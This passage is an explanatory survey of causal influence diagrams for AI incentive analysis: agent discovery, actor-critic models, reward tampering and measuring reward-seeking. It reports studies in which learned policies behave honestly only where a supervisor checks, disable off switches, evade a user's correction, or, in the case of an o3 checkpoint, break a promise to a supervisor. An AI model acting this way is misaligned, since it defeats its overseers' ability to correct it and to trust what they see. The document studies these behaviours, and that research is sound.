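To apply the definition, an experimenter has to change how the world responds to an action, but an ordinary causal graph has no node for this. A mechanized causal graph therefore gives every ordinary variable one extra parent, its mechanism, which is the rule or probability distribution by which the variable depends on its direct causes. For the mouse on ice, the mechanism of position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism of the mouse's choice is its decision rule.

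Mechanisms can have arrows between them. An arrow from the ice's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule means changing how the ice behaves would change how the mouse chooses. Mechanisms can form a loop, unlike ordinary variables, because two agents may each adapt to the other's decision rule.

Mechanisms are easier to picture if the mouse plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. Changing a mechanism then means making the same change in every round, so that the mouse can adjust. Measuring its decision rule means watching many rounds after it has stopped learning. Changing an ordinary variable means interfering in one of those later rounds, when the mouse can no longer adapt. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) applies the same idea to several agents, treating an intervention made before they settle on policies as acting on a mechanism node and a later one as acting on an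 ordinary node. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to interventions that only some of the agents can see.

### The discovery procedure

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure:

1. Take any two nodes, mechanisms included. Hold all the other nodes fixed and vary one of the two. If the other one's distribution changes, draw an arrow to it. Repeat for every pair, in both directions.
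2. For each arrow from the mechanism of a variable *W* to the mechanism of a variable *V*, make everything directly downstream of *W* ignore *W*. If *V*'s mechanism still responds to *W*'s mechanism, then *V* adapts to *W* for its own sake, and not because of what *W* leads to.
3. For each arrow that passes, make everything directly downstream of *V* ignore *V*. If *V*'s mechanism now stops responding, it was adapting because of *V*'s consequences. An arrow that passes both tests is called terminal.
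4. Label *V* a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and label *W* a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance nodes.
5. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities.

In a chain of three variables whose mechanisms don't affect one another, the procedure finds no decisions or utilities, and the result is an ordinary causal graph.

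Another algorithm works in the opposite direction, taking a finished influence diagram and deriving which mechanisms the decision rule should respond to. A modeler can use this to check the diagram. If the diagram implies that a system would adapt to some change, and the modeler is confident that it wouldn't, the diagram is wrong.

### What the procedure assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

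- Directed paths from an agent's decisions to its utilities tie all of them together into one group, and each agent has a separate group.
- Whatever the mechanisms are, every agent chooses optimally in every situation, given what the others do.
- An agent that is indifferent between several rules breaks the tie in the same way every time.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
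- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way.

The last assumption is realistic in a software simulation but not for a social network, where nobody can dictate how a voter's opinion responds to a post. Optimal choice is also a strong assumption for a learning system. Kenton and colleagues have a weaker result with less demanding assumptions. The procedure will still find a decision if the graph includes something the agent is trying to influence, and if the experimenter can change its mechanism in a way that the agent notices and has reason to respond to. But under these conditions it may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

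In the online discussion of the paper, one of Kenton and colleagues wrote that the experiment is valuable mainly because someone could run it in principle, which helps to ground people's thinking. Used this way, the procedure is a thought experiment in which the modeler asks, for each part of a system, whether that part would have been different if its effects had been different.

Even a thought experiment needs a list of which nodes are mechanisms, and the definition doesn't supply one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows that the choice of mechanism nodes can decide the result. It presents essentially the same model of a mouse and some cheese with and without mechanism nodes, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. In the online discussion, the reply to a similar objection was that repeated play provides a natural division,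 because whatever stays constant across rounds is a mechanism. That works well for a system in training, but Roman Leventov, commenting on the post by Kenton and colleagues, pointed out that it works less well for agents that reflect on their plans, since a person can abandon a policy after a single event.

### An actor and a critic

Actor-critic systems show how much depends on the labels. These are reinforcement learning systems with two parts that learn. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Kenton and colleagues model a single step with six variables:

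- *Q*, the critic's list of estimates, one for each action
- *A*, the actor's action
- *S*, the state that results
- *R*, the reward
- *Y*, the critic's estimate for the action taken, so *Y* = *Q*(*A*)
- *W*, the critic's accuracy, defined as −(*R* − *Y*)²

The action *A* affects the reward *R* through the state *S*, and the critic's accuracy *W* depends on the reward and the critic's estimate of it, *Y*. The arrows are therefore *A* → *S* → *R* → *W*, *A* → *Y*, *Q* → *Y* and *Y* → *W*. There is no arrow from *Q* to *A* because the critic influences the actor by shaping the actor's decision rule, which is an influence between mechanisms.

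The example comes from an objection that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made privately in 2019. He doubted that incentive analysis was reliable, because an apparently reasonable diagram of this system gives the wrong answer. In that diagram, only the critic is an agent, with *Q* as its decision, *W* as its utility, and *A* as a chance node. The only directed path from *Q* to *W* runs through *Y*, so according to the diagram, the critic has no instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward. Yet to anyone watching it learn, the system would appear to be trying to influence both.

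To see what the procedure would find, suppose going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns 3. The actor usually goes right but occasionally tries left, so the critic learns the estimates (1, 3). We then change the mechanism of the state so that the two rewards swap.

- If the actor's rule stays fixed, the critic's estimates change to (3, 1). The critic's rule therefore responds to the state's mechanism.
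- If the critic's estimates stay at (1, 3), the actor keeps going right, even though this now earns less. The actor's rule does not respond directly to the state's mechanism.
- If the critic's estimates change to (3, 1), the actor switches to going left. The actor's rule responds to the critic's rule.

The actor's rule has a terminal arrow from the mechanism of *Y*, and the critic's rule has one from the mechanism of *W*, so *A* and *Q* are both decisions. They belong to different agents because no terminal arrows connect them. Labeling *A* as a chance node in the critic-only diagram was a mistake, because the actor adapts.

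Correcting the label doesn't restore the missing incentive, because the corrected diagram has two agents and the criterion for an instrumental control incentive applies only to diagrams with one agent. Applying the criterion to each agent separately wouldn't help. The actor's path to its own utility is *A* → *Y* and the critic's is *Q* → *Y* → *W*, so neither passes through the state or the reward. The path that does, *A* → *S* → *R* → *W*, runs from the actor's decision to the critic's utility. Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers need a new concept of incentives for several agents, which should capture the actor and critic's combined influence.

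A coarser diagram gives the expected answer without any new concept. It keeps only *A* → *S* → *R*, with the action as the decision and the reward as the utility. Because the critic is no longer a separate part that the experimenter can hold fixed, the actor's rule responds to changes in how the state works. The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this diagram as accurate as the two-agent one, but less detailed.

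Leventov argued for a single agent from the start. He read the textbook algorithm as making the critic's estimates part of the mechanism behind the actor's decision, so they shouldn't be modeled as a separate decision. Kenton expects that merging variables won't change whether a diagram contains any agent, although it can change how many agents there are and which variables count as decisions and utilities. He had no proof of this. Until someone proves it, an analyst who finds no incentive in a diagram of several learning components should also draw a diagram with those components merged and check whether the finding still holds.

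### When a human can override the agent

The next case depends on what exactly the agent chooses. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies systems in which the action an agent chooses may differ from the one that occurs. For example, a supervisor might block a dangerous move, or a damaged motor might not respond. The paper's model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds a rule that determines which action occurs, given the agent's policy and the current state. Because the rule can depend on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who inspects how the agent would behave in other states.

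A learner can avoid such modifications in two ways. It can steer toward states where they constrain it less, for instance by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call the motive for this an adversarial state incentive. It can also shape its policy so that the supervisor doesn't step in, and they call the motive for that an adversarial policy incentive.

In their diagram, the decision node is the entire policy, and an arrow runs into it from the modification rule. A reader could read this arrow as an information link and think the agent knows at each step whether the supervisor will intervene. Kenton and colleagues redraw the diagram with a separate decision for each step, followed by a chance node for the action that actually occurs. The agent sees the state but not the override. An arrow from the override's mechanism to the agent's decision rule shows that the policy can adapt to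 the supervisor.

A decision is what the agent does in one situation, with the information available there. A decision rule specifies what the agent does in every situation, and in these systems training produces the rule. A modeler who confuses the two assumes the agent has information it doesn't have.

Even the corrected diagram shows only how an optimal agent would respond. Langlois and Everitt proved that common learning algorithms differ:

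- Q-learning estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the best available action will follow. It learns the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever modified its actions.
- Sarsa assumes that the next action will follow its current policy, and this has two versions when actions can change. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action its policy would choose next, and it ends up ignoring modifications just as Q-learning does.
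- "Empirical" Sarsa uses the next action that actually occurs. If it settles on a policy, that policy takes account of future modifications but ignores modifications to the current action.
- Evolution strategies favor whichever policies earn the most reward, so they take account of every modification.

They tested this in a small environment where the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, but ends up in the other one 10% of the time. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. When the agent is in reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the results below. The average rewards follow from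 the rules of the environment, without discounting.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes honestly | exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. The evolved policy does better by behaving well only where the supervisor is checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

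In two further environments, the agent could disable an off switch or drink whisky that would make its later moves erratic. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. None behaved well in both environments, because each algorithm either accounts for changes to its actions or ignores them. Virtual Sarsa ignores these changes even though it learns from its own current policy, which counts against earlier researchers' suggestion that learning from the current policy explains the difference.

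A designer can get both behaviors from Q-learning by treating drunkenness as part of the environment and recording the action the agent chose instead of the one that occurred. Q-learning then learns that moves go wrong after whisky, while still ignoring the off switch. In this case, where the modeler draws the line between agent and environment also determines which actions go into the training data. This approach isn't available when the action modification depends on more than the agent's policy in the current state.

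Q-learning also exposes a weakness in the discovery procedure. To check that a choice is a decision, the experimenter cuts it off from its effects, here by having the supervisor pick every action at random. A Q-learner that watches those random actions still learns which ones lead to reward, so the action it would choose still changes when the rewards change. Strictly applied, the procedure therefore doesn't classify its choice as a decision. The proof doesn't cover this case, because a Q-learner that ignores overrides doesn't choose optimally, but many people would want to call it an agent.

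### Frozen policies and the processes that produce them

A system may count as adaptive only if the modeler includes the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat connected to a heater. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat does not adapt, so on its own it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

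The same goes for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process meets the definition. Once training ends, the policy no longer changes, and in general it doesn't qualify by itself. For example, the evolved policy that behaves honestly in simulation would keep behaving honestly after the supervisor stopped checking, even though it gained nothing by it.

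An incentive finding predicts different things depending on what the decision node represents. If the node represents the output of training, an incentive to disable an off switch means that training tends to favor policies that disable it. A finished policy won't necessarily notice a new off switch and work out how to disable that one. A system that keeps learning while in use, or that can reason about new circumstances, may do so, and could meet the definition of an agent without its training process.

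Including the creator can make almost anything part of an agent. A commenter on *Discovering Agents* asked whether a spinal reflex or an ant's decision to fight counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors replied that both reflect agency in the evolution that produced them, and proposed distinguishing "proper agents", which can adapt on their own, from systems that only inherit their agency. Humans would be proper agents because they can adjust to a new environment without evolving again. The author described these ideas as half-developed.

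### Where the procedure fails

The procedure can mislabel agents when its first assumption doesn't hold. In an assistance game, a human and a robot work toward the same utility. The human knows their own preferences, but the robot has to infer them from the human's actions. Kenton and colleagues find that the procedure gets the arrows between mechanisms right but doesn't separate the human from the robot. It assigns every decision to a single agent because terminal arrows connect all the decisions to the shared utility. Kenton and colleagues suggest that testing which agent remembers what might distinguish the two, but they hadn't developed such a test.

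The procedure can also miss an agent. For example, a city sets a parking fine that affects drivers' utility, and where drivers park affects the city's utility. If drivers choose where to park based on what they know of the city's general policy, no directed path runs from any particular fine to the city's utility. The policy still matters to the city, because drivers adapt to it. In a diagram with this structure, the procedure labels the city's decision and utility as chance nodes. Its assumptions rule out agents that exploit the effect of their decision rule on other agents, and Kenton and colleagues leave open which real systems learn to do this. Threats and reputations work this way, so this limitation could matter for AI systems that negotiate.

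### Measuring goal-directedness

Later work has mostly tried to measure how goal-directed a system is, instead of sorting systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott and colleagues build their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. They start with a variable that might be a decision and a utility it might be optimizing. For each level of competence, they find the most random policy that achieves it, and they ask how well the best-fitting of these policies predicts the system's behavior compared with guessing. For a single decision with *n* options, the measure is

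$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid \text{observations})\big] - \log\frac{1}{n}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ favors options with higher expected utility more strongly as *β* rises. A mouse that sees where the cheese is and goes toward it 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that always goes toward it scores the maximum of 0.69, and so does one that always runs away, since both are perfectly predictable from the same utility.

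The measure does not require mechanism nodes, and it can give a frozen policy a high score. However, it depends only on how a system behaves in the circumstances it actually encounters. If a modeler treated the size of the rock in the pipe as a decision and low water flow as its utility, the rock would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not carry over to new conditions and suggest applying it to behavior under interventions, which would bring it closer to the test in *Discovering Agents*.

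The goal-directedness score also depends on which variables the modeler chooses. With a flexible enough set of utilities, any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. If the modeler leaves out the variable the system is really pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of their counterexamples are weak. They describe a mouse in a grid with no cheese and another that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They argue that random and purposeful behavior look the same in such cases. But if no choice affects utility, the measure gives every policy a score of zero, which seems right.

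Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behavior in one grid doesn't show which. They also argue that the calculations become intractable when agents respond to one another. On their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, which is close to what Kenton and colleagues say about decision and utility labels.

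Researchers have also begun to test language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates ability from willingness by comparing how well a model does on a combined task with how well it could do given its measured skills. Most of the models it tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not fully use their abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks at a model's internal activations as well as its behavior, on the grounds that a capable system with the wrong goal may behave well because doing so is useful to it.

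There is still no agreed test for which parts of a system are agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria, lists adaptation as one of five components of goal-directed behavior, along with intentionality, resilience, goal complexity and goal execution. One scale it describes runs from purely reactive systems at level 0 to self-directed ones at level 4. A modeler can't use a score of 2 directly in an influence diagram, because each node must either be a decision or not.

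## Deciding what the agent is taken to optimize

The utility node in an influence diagram represents a hypothesis about what the agent maximizes. Changing that hypothesis can reverse a finding about the agent's incentives, even if the rest of the graph stays the same. For example, the graph of the click-maximizing recommender admits an instrumental control incentive on its users' opinions. If the recommender instead maximizes the fees advertisers pay for each post it shows, utility depends only on the post and the incentive disappears, even though posts still change opinions. A finding of "no incentive" therefore applies only if the agent maximizes the utility in the diagram.

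Modelers tend to use the quantity rewarded in training as the agent's utility, because engineers can usually look it up. The modelers then have to decide whether the agent can change how that reward is calculated, and whether the trained system pursues reward at all.

### A reward function within the agent's reach

In reinforcement learning, a reward function takes the state of the environment and returns a number. It is usually a program on some computer, and a capable agent might find a way to alter it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, model this by giving the reward function its own node at each time step. The agent's first action can then affect its reward in two ways:

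- action 1 → state 2 → reward 2
- action 1 → reward function 2 → reward 2

The designer wants the agent to use the first path. The second path makes tampering possible, and a diagram without a node for the reward function can't show it. The environment's behavior doesn't determine which part of the environment is the reward function, so the modeler has to decide. The modeler also has to decide which changes to the reward function are legitimate, since a user may want to correct a faulty one.

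In the paper's running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is

$$\theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

where each *θ* is +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks and penalize diamonds. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip either setting itself by stepping on a particular square. A standard agent, which maximizes the reward it will actually receive, sets both to +1 and collects everything.

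### Scoring the future by the current reward function

Current-reward-function optimization, an idea that may go back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, removes the second path. A standard agent choosing an action at time *k* maximizes the expected value of the first sum below, and a current-reward-function agent maximizes that of the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

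Here $S_t$ is the state at time *t*, $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at that time, and *m* is the last step. The second agent can still alter tomorrow's reward function, but that doesn't change how it scores tomorrow's state. It would benefit if its current reward function were different, but that function is already fixed when it acts.

One path through the reward function can remain. The agent will choose its next action by the reward function in force at that time, so changing the function changes what the agent does next:

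- action 1 → reward function 2 → action 2 → state 3 → score of state 3 under reward function 1

An agent that takes into account that its reward function may change has an incentive to preserve it, so that its later actions serve its present goal. The algorithm for such an agent starts with the last action and works backward. When it reaches the first action, the later ones already follow known rules, so the modeler can treat them as chance nodes and use the single-agent path criterion.

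This path also disappears if the agent plans as though it will choose all its later actions using its current reward function. Such an agent may be wrong about its own future, but it has no incentive to protect or change its reward function.

To put numbers on this, suppose the grid holds two rocks and one diamond, with room for all of them in the goal area. Once each agent has finished collecting, it gets the following reward per step:

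| Agent | What it does | Reward under the settings then in force | Reward the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | sets both values to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, anticipates later changes | avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores later changes | lets the user correct it and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The second agent never touches the settings, but Everitt and colleagues also count evading a correction as tampering.

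These conclusions depend on the diagrams leaving out certain arrows. The diagrams assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The diagrams also assume that the score of a state doesn't depend on which reward function is in force at that time. For the agent that anticipates changes, the reward function must also carry no information about how the environment works. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

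### Which drawing the training setup supports

The standard diagram is appropriate when a system learns from a stream of rewards calculated in the environment where it acts. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter write in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that this setup gives most reinforcement learning algorithms an incentive to tamper with their rewards. A modeler can leave the reward function out of the diagram if the agent cannot reach it, for instance because engineers have isolated or encrypted it. Everitt and colleagues doubt that such defenses would hold against a sufficiently capable agent.

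The current-reward-function diagram requires an algorithm that can query the reward function and score predicted futures with its current version. In a variant of the grid, the agent could push a word to change which objects earned reward. Everitt and colleagues trained one agent to estimate separately the numbers of rocks and diamonds it would bring to the goal area, and to maximize the number of whichever object currently earned reward. It earned less reward than a standard agent but was much better at collecting diamonds. Whether an agent anticipates changes to its reward function also depends on the algorithm. Some versions of Sarsa may anticipate them, while Q-learning may not, which matches how these algorithms respond to a supervisor's overrides.

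Small coding decisions can change which diagram is right. Another design in the reward-tampering paper treats the user's intended reward function as a hidden variable that the agent learns about from data. A programmer might have the agent make a best guess at that function from the data so far and score possible futures by that guess. The agent would then ignore everything it could learn along the way, so it would be the third agent in the table. Under the intended design, the agent anticipates its own learning and so has an incentive to make the user's data more informative. That is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

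An agent can also leave the reward function alone and falsify its input, which in the grid amounts to taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Scoring by the current reward function doesn't help, because that function rewards the false picture too. One remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the state instead of its latest observation, but this works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

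### From training reward to learned goal

All these diagrams represent the agent as maximizing some version of its reward. Critics object that reward shapes a trained system but need not become its goal. In policy-gradient methods, which are commonly used to train neural networks, reward determines how strongly an update reinforces what the network just did. Suppose engineers reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognizing trash and moving toward it. They strengthen reasoning about reward only if such reasoning was already guiding the robot. If the robot later discovers a button that produces reward, it may have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of clearing trash.

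Training selects for high reward and, equally, for anything that always accompanies it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

Defenders of incentive analysis can reply that it describes optimal or well-trained policies. Everitt and colleagues take roughly this position. Their paper covers only whether the training objective is right, not whether the learned system adopts it, and they expect the incentives to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them.

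Under this reply the theorems still hold, but they predict less. The usual proofs that a learner will reach an optimal policy require it to try every action, which no robot or language model does. Training can't reinforce tampering that never occurs, so a diagram with reward as its utility shows what training would reinforce if the system tried it. To predict what a trained system will do in a new situation, the modeler also needs evidence about what the system learned to pursue.

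The objection is weaker for language models than for robots trained from scratch. Language models are pretrained on text that discusses reward, so they may already reason about it when reinforcement learning begins, and training can reinforce that reasoning.

Højmark and colleagues tested this directly. In the chain action → outcome → grader's verdict, a model might be optimizing the outcome or the verdict, and it behaves the same either way as long as the grader rewards the intended outcome. To separate the two, they changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy on thousands of synthetic documents implying that the grader prefers one behavior while users or the developer prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. If the copies' behavior differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the model is to that extent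 seeking reward. This resembles the adaptation test in *Discovering Agents*, but it changes beliefs about a mechanism instead of the mechanism itself.

The experimenters first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. They then applied it to checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 model that had not had safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. On 14 coding evaluations, the grader's supposed preferences about style also tended to gain influence as training went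 on.

Other results fit the objection better. Anthropic trained a Claude model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, but the model almost never rewrote its own reward function when it had the chance. A system can also cheat without pursuing reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that a model may skip difficult software tests out of habit, without considering how anyone will grade it. They also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat for reward. In one model, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. The shift grew far less in the other model.

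Even a large shift doesn't show where the utility node belongs. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish the two. In the second case, the grader's verdict is a chance node on the path to what the model values, and the model has no reason to please graders who can no longer affect it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other motivations close to reward-seeking that carry different risks, and rates them as at least comparably plausible.

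### What behavior reveals about beliefs and goals

If an analyst can't tell a system's goal from its training objective, they might try to infer it from the system's behavior. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can learn from behavior even when the goal is known. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever maximizes expected utility in that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about what each decision leads to in its training environment. The observer tries to predict what the agent will choose after the environment changes, using data on every decision and its results in training, but without seeing the agent's model.

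Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient. Treatment 1 helps three of them and treatment 0 helps two, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Two of the five types have the same blood pressure, and treatment 1 helps both of these, while treatment 0 helps only one. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that sets their blood pressure to that level.

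Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit all the training data. In the first, treatment 1 will now help 80% of patients and treatment 0 will help 20%. In the second, treatment 1 will help 40% and treatment 0 will help 80%. An AI that had learned the first model would keep choosing treatment 1, but one that had learned the second would switch to treatment 0.

The range of possible beliefs depends on the share of patients the data cover. Among the 40% of patients who already had the relevant blood pressure, treatment 1 helps more people than treatment 0, and the difference equals 20% of all patients. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure changed, so they could shift the comparison by up to 60 percentage points in either direction. The AI may therefore believe that the advantage of treatment 1 is anywhere between −40 and +80 points. If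 the whole range were above zero, the observer could rule out treatment 0. Ruling out a treatment is easier when the change creates conditions that were already common in training.

Bellot and colleagues prove that, for changes that set variables to known values, no method can give a narrower range from the same data and assumptions. Observing the agent in more environments or knowing part of the causal structure can narrow the range. However, if the observer knows that some variable will behave differently but not how, the data rule out nothing.

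Predicting an AI's choices is harder when its goal is uncertain. Suppose the AI has learned to pursue its own notion of health, and that patients who are healthy by the official measure have at least a 90% chance of counting as healthy by the AI's. The lower bound on treatment 1's advantage then falls from −40 to −64 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the bound falls to −100, and past behavior gives no information about future choices.

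Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behavior, even when its goal is known. For example, if a decision is fair when the person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, then any behavior is consistent with the AI believing that its decisions are fair.

Incentive diagrams usually use one graph for both the world and the agent's beliefs about it, but the medical example shows that the two can differ. The AI was right about the effects of both treatments in training, but a correct diagram of the hospital might still give the wrong prediction of what the AI does once the drug arrives.

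### Splitting utility into a sum

The standard definition of utility as the sum of all utility nodes is another assumption about the agent's goal. Suppose a program decides whether to run a heater (*h* = 1 or 0) when the weather is cold (*w* = 1) or mild (*w* = −1) with equal probability. If utility is *h* + *w*, the modeler can draw one utility node for the heater and another for the weather. The program should always run the heater, so observing the weather has no value. If utility is *h* × *w*, the diagram needs a single utility node with arrows from both the heater decision and the weather. The program averages 0 without observing the weather but can average 1/2 if it observes the weather first, so the weather has value of information.

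A modeler who wrongly splits the utility into separate nodes would miss an incentive to gather information. The path criterion for instrumental control incentives is less sensitive to how the utility is split, because merging utility nodes doesn't create or remove paths from the decision through other variables to utility.

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* proposes a rule for when a split is reasonable. It defines the value of *x* given *y* as what *x* adds once *y* is in place:

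$$u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y)$$

According to the rule, once a variable's direct effects are fixed, nothing except possibly its causes should make a difference to what the variable adds. Total utility then splits into one term per variable:

$$u(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u(X_i \mid \text{direct effects of } X_i)$$

The rule applies only if the graph includes every shared effect of any two variables. For example, you might value orange juice and a medicine separately until you learn that together they cause a nasty side effect. The heater and the weather also share an effect, the room's temperature. Once the modeler adds temperature and attaches the utility to it, the graph correctly admits value of information on the weather.

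This supports a weaker split of utility than many diagrams use. Each term can depend on a variable and its direct effects, so all of them need arrows into that term's utility node. A utility node for one variable alone is justified only if the variable's contribution to utility doesn't depend on its effects. The usual sum of rewards over time is a special case in which the states form a chain and this condition holds.

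The paper derives the rule partly from the principle that one should judge actions by their effects. The rule is also a standard for reasonable preferences, so it is not evidence about what a neural network has learned. If engineers wrote the reward as a sum, their code justifies separate utility nodes for the training objective, but a learned goal might not split the same way.

The definition of added value can also expose a mistake in the reward. Engineers sometimes reward a step toward a goal as well as the goal. If a delivery robot earns 1 for delivering a parcel and 0.1 each time it picks one up, it can earn more by picking up and dropping the same parcel twelve times than by delivering it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which even slightly confusing means with ends leads an optimizer to perform poorly on the true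 reward function. Picking up the parcel adds no value when the delivery outcome is held fixed, so the pickup should not have its own utility node in a diagram of what the engineers want.

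## Drawing and omitting arrows

Once the modeler has chosen the nodes and their types, they have to decide for each pair whether one directly influences the other. Everitt and colleagues use the example of a program that predicts the grades of applicants to a university. The program sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. In this hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grades:

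- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- predicted grade → accuracy
- high school ⇢ predicted grade
- gender ⇢ predicted grade

The high school is a requisite observation, so the minimal reduction keeps the path race → high school ⇢ predicted grade, and the graph admits a response incentive on race. Gender carries no information about grades here, so the reduction removes its information link, and the graph admits no response incentive on gender.

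*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is unfair in this sense exactly when there is a response incentive on the sensitive attribute. Without that incentive, a badly trained program that sees gender could still treat men and women differently, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

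### Why a missing arrow is the stronger claim

The graph has seven variables, and arrows join only seven of their 21 pairs. An arrow from gender to grade would allow an effect of any size in either direction, including no effect. Leaving the arrow out means gender has no direct effect on anyone's grade.

Modelers often act as if drawing an arrow requires evidence but omitting one doesn't. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 health research articles that used causal diagrams. Only 144 made a diagram available, and the median diagram contained 46% of the possible arrows. Eight articles cited support for at least one arrow, and none reported checking the diagram against the data. Tennant and colleagues recommend that researchers generally assume an arrow between any two variables and justify the ones they omit. *DAG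 With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)* (2020) proposes displaying the omitted and reversed arrows on top of the original diagram so that readers can see the alternatives.

If a diagram has an arrow from every earlier variable to every later one, it admits a response incentive on everything before the decision and an instrumental control incentive on everything between the decision and the utility. The analyst then learns only the order of events. A useful diagram must therefore omit some arrows, and each omission needs a justification.

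Suppose gender does affect grades, perhaps because lecturers mark men and women differently. The modeler then adds an arrow from gender to grade. Knowing the high school doesn't block this path, so gender becomes a requisite observation, and the graph admits a response incentive on it. The program, its inputs and its objective are the same as before.

The result is the same however weak the effect is, because the arrow allows an effect of any size. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, women's grades average *d* points higher at every school, and the program minimizes its expected squared error. Its best prediction is *d* points higher for a woman than for a man from the same school, and using gender reduces the expected squared error by *d*²/4. This reduction is 0.25 if *d* is 1 and a million times smaller if *d* is 0.001, but the program has a response incentive on gender in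 both cases. If the program could predict only to the nearest tenth of a point, an effect of 0.001 would change its prediction only at schools whose average is almost exactly halfway between two tenths.

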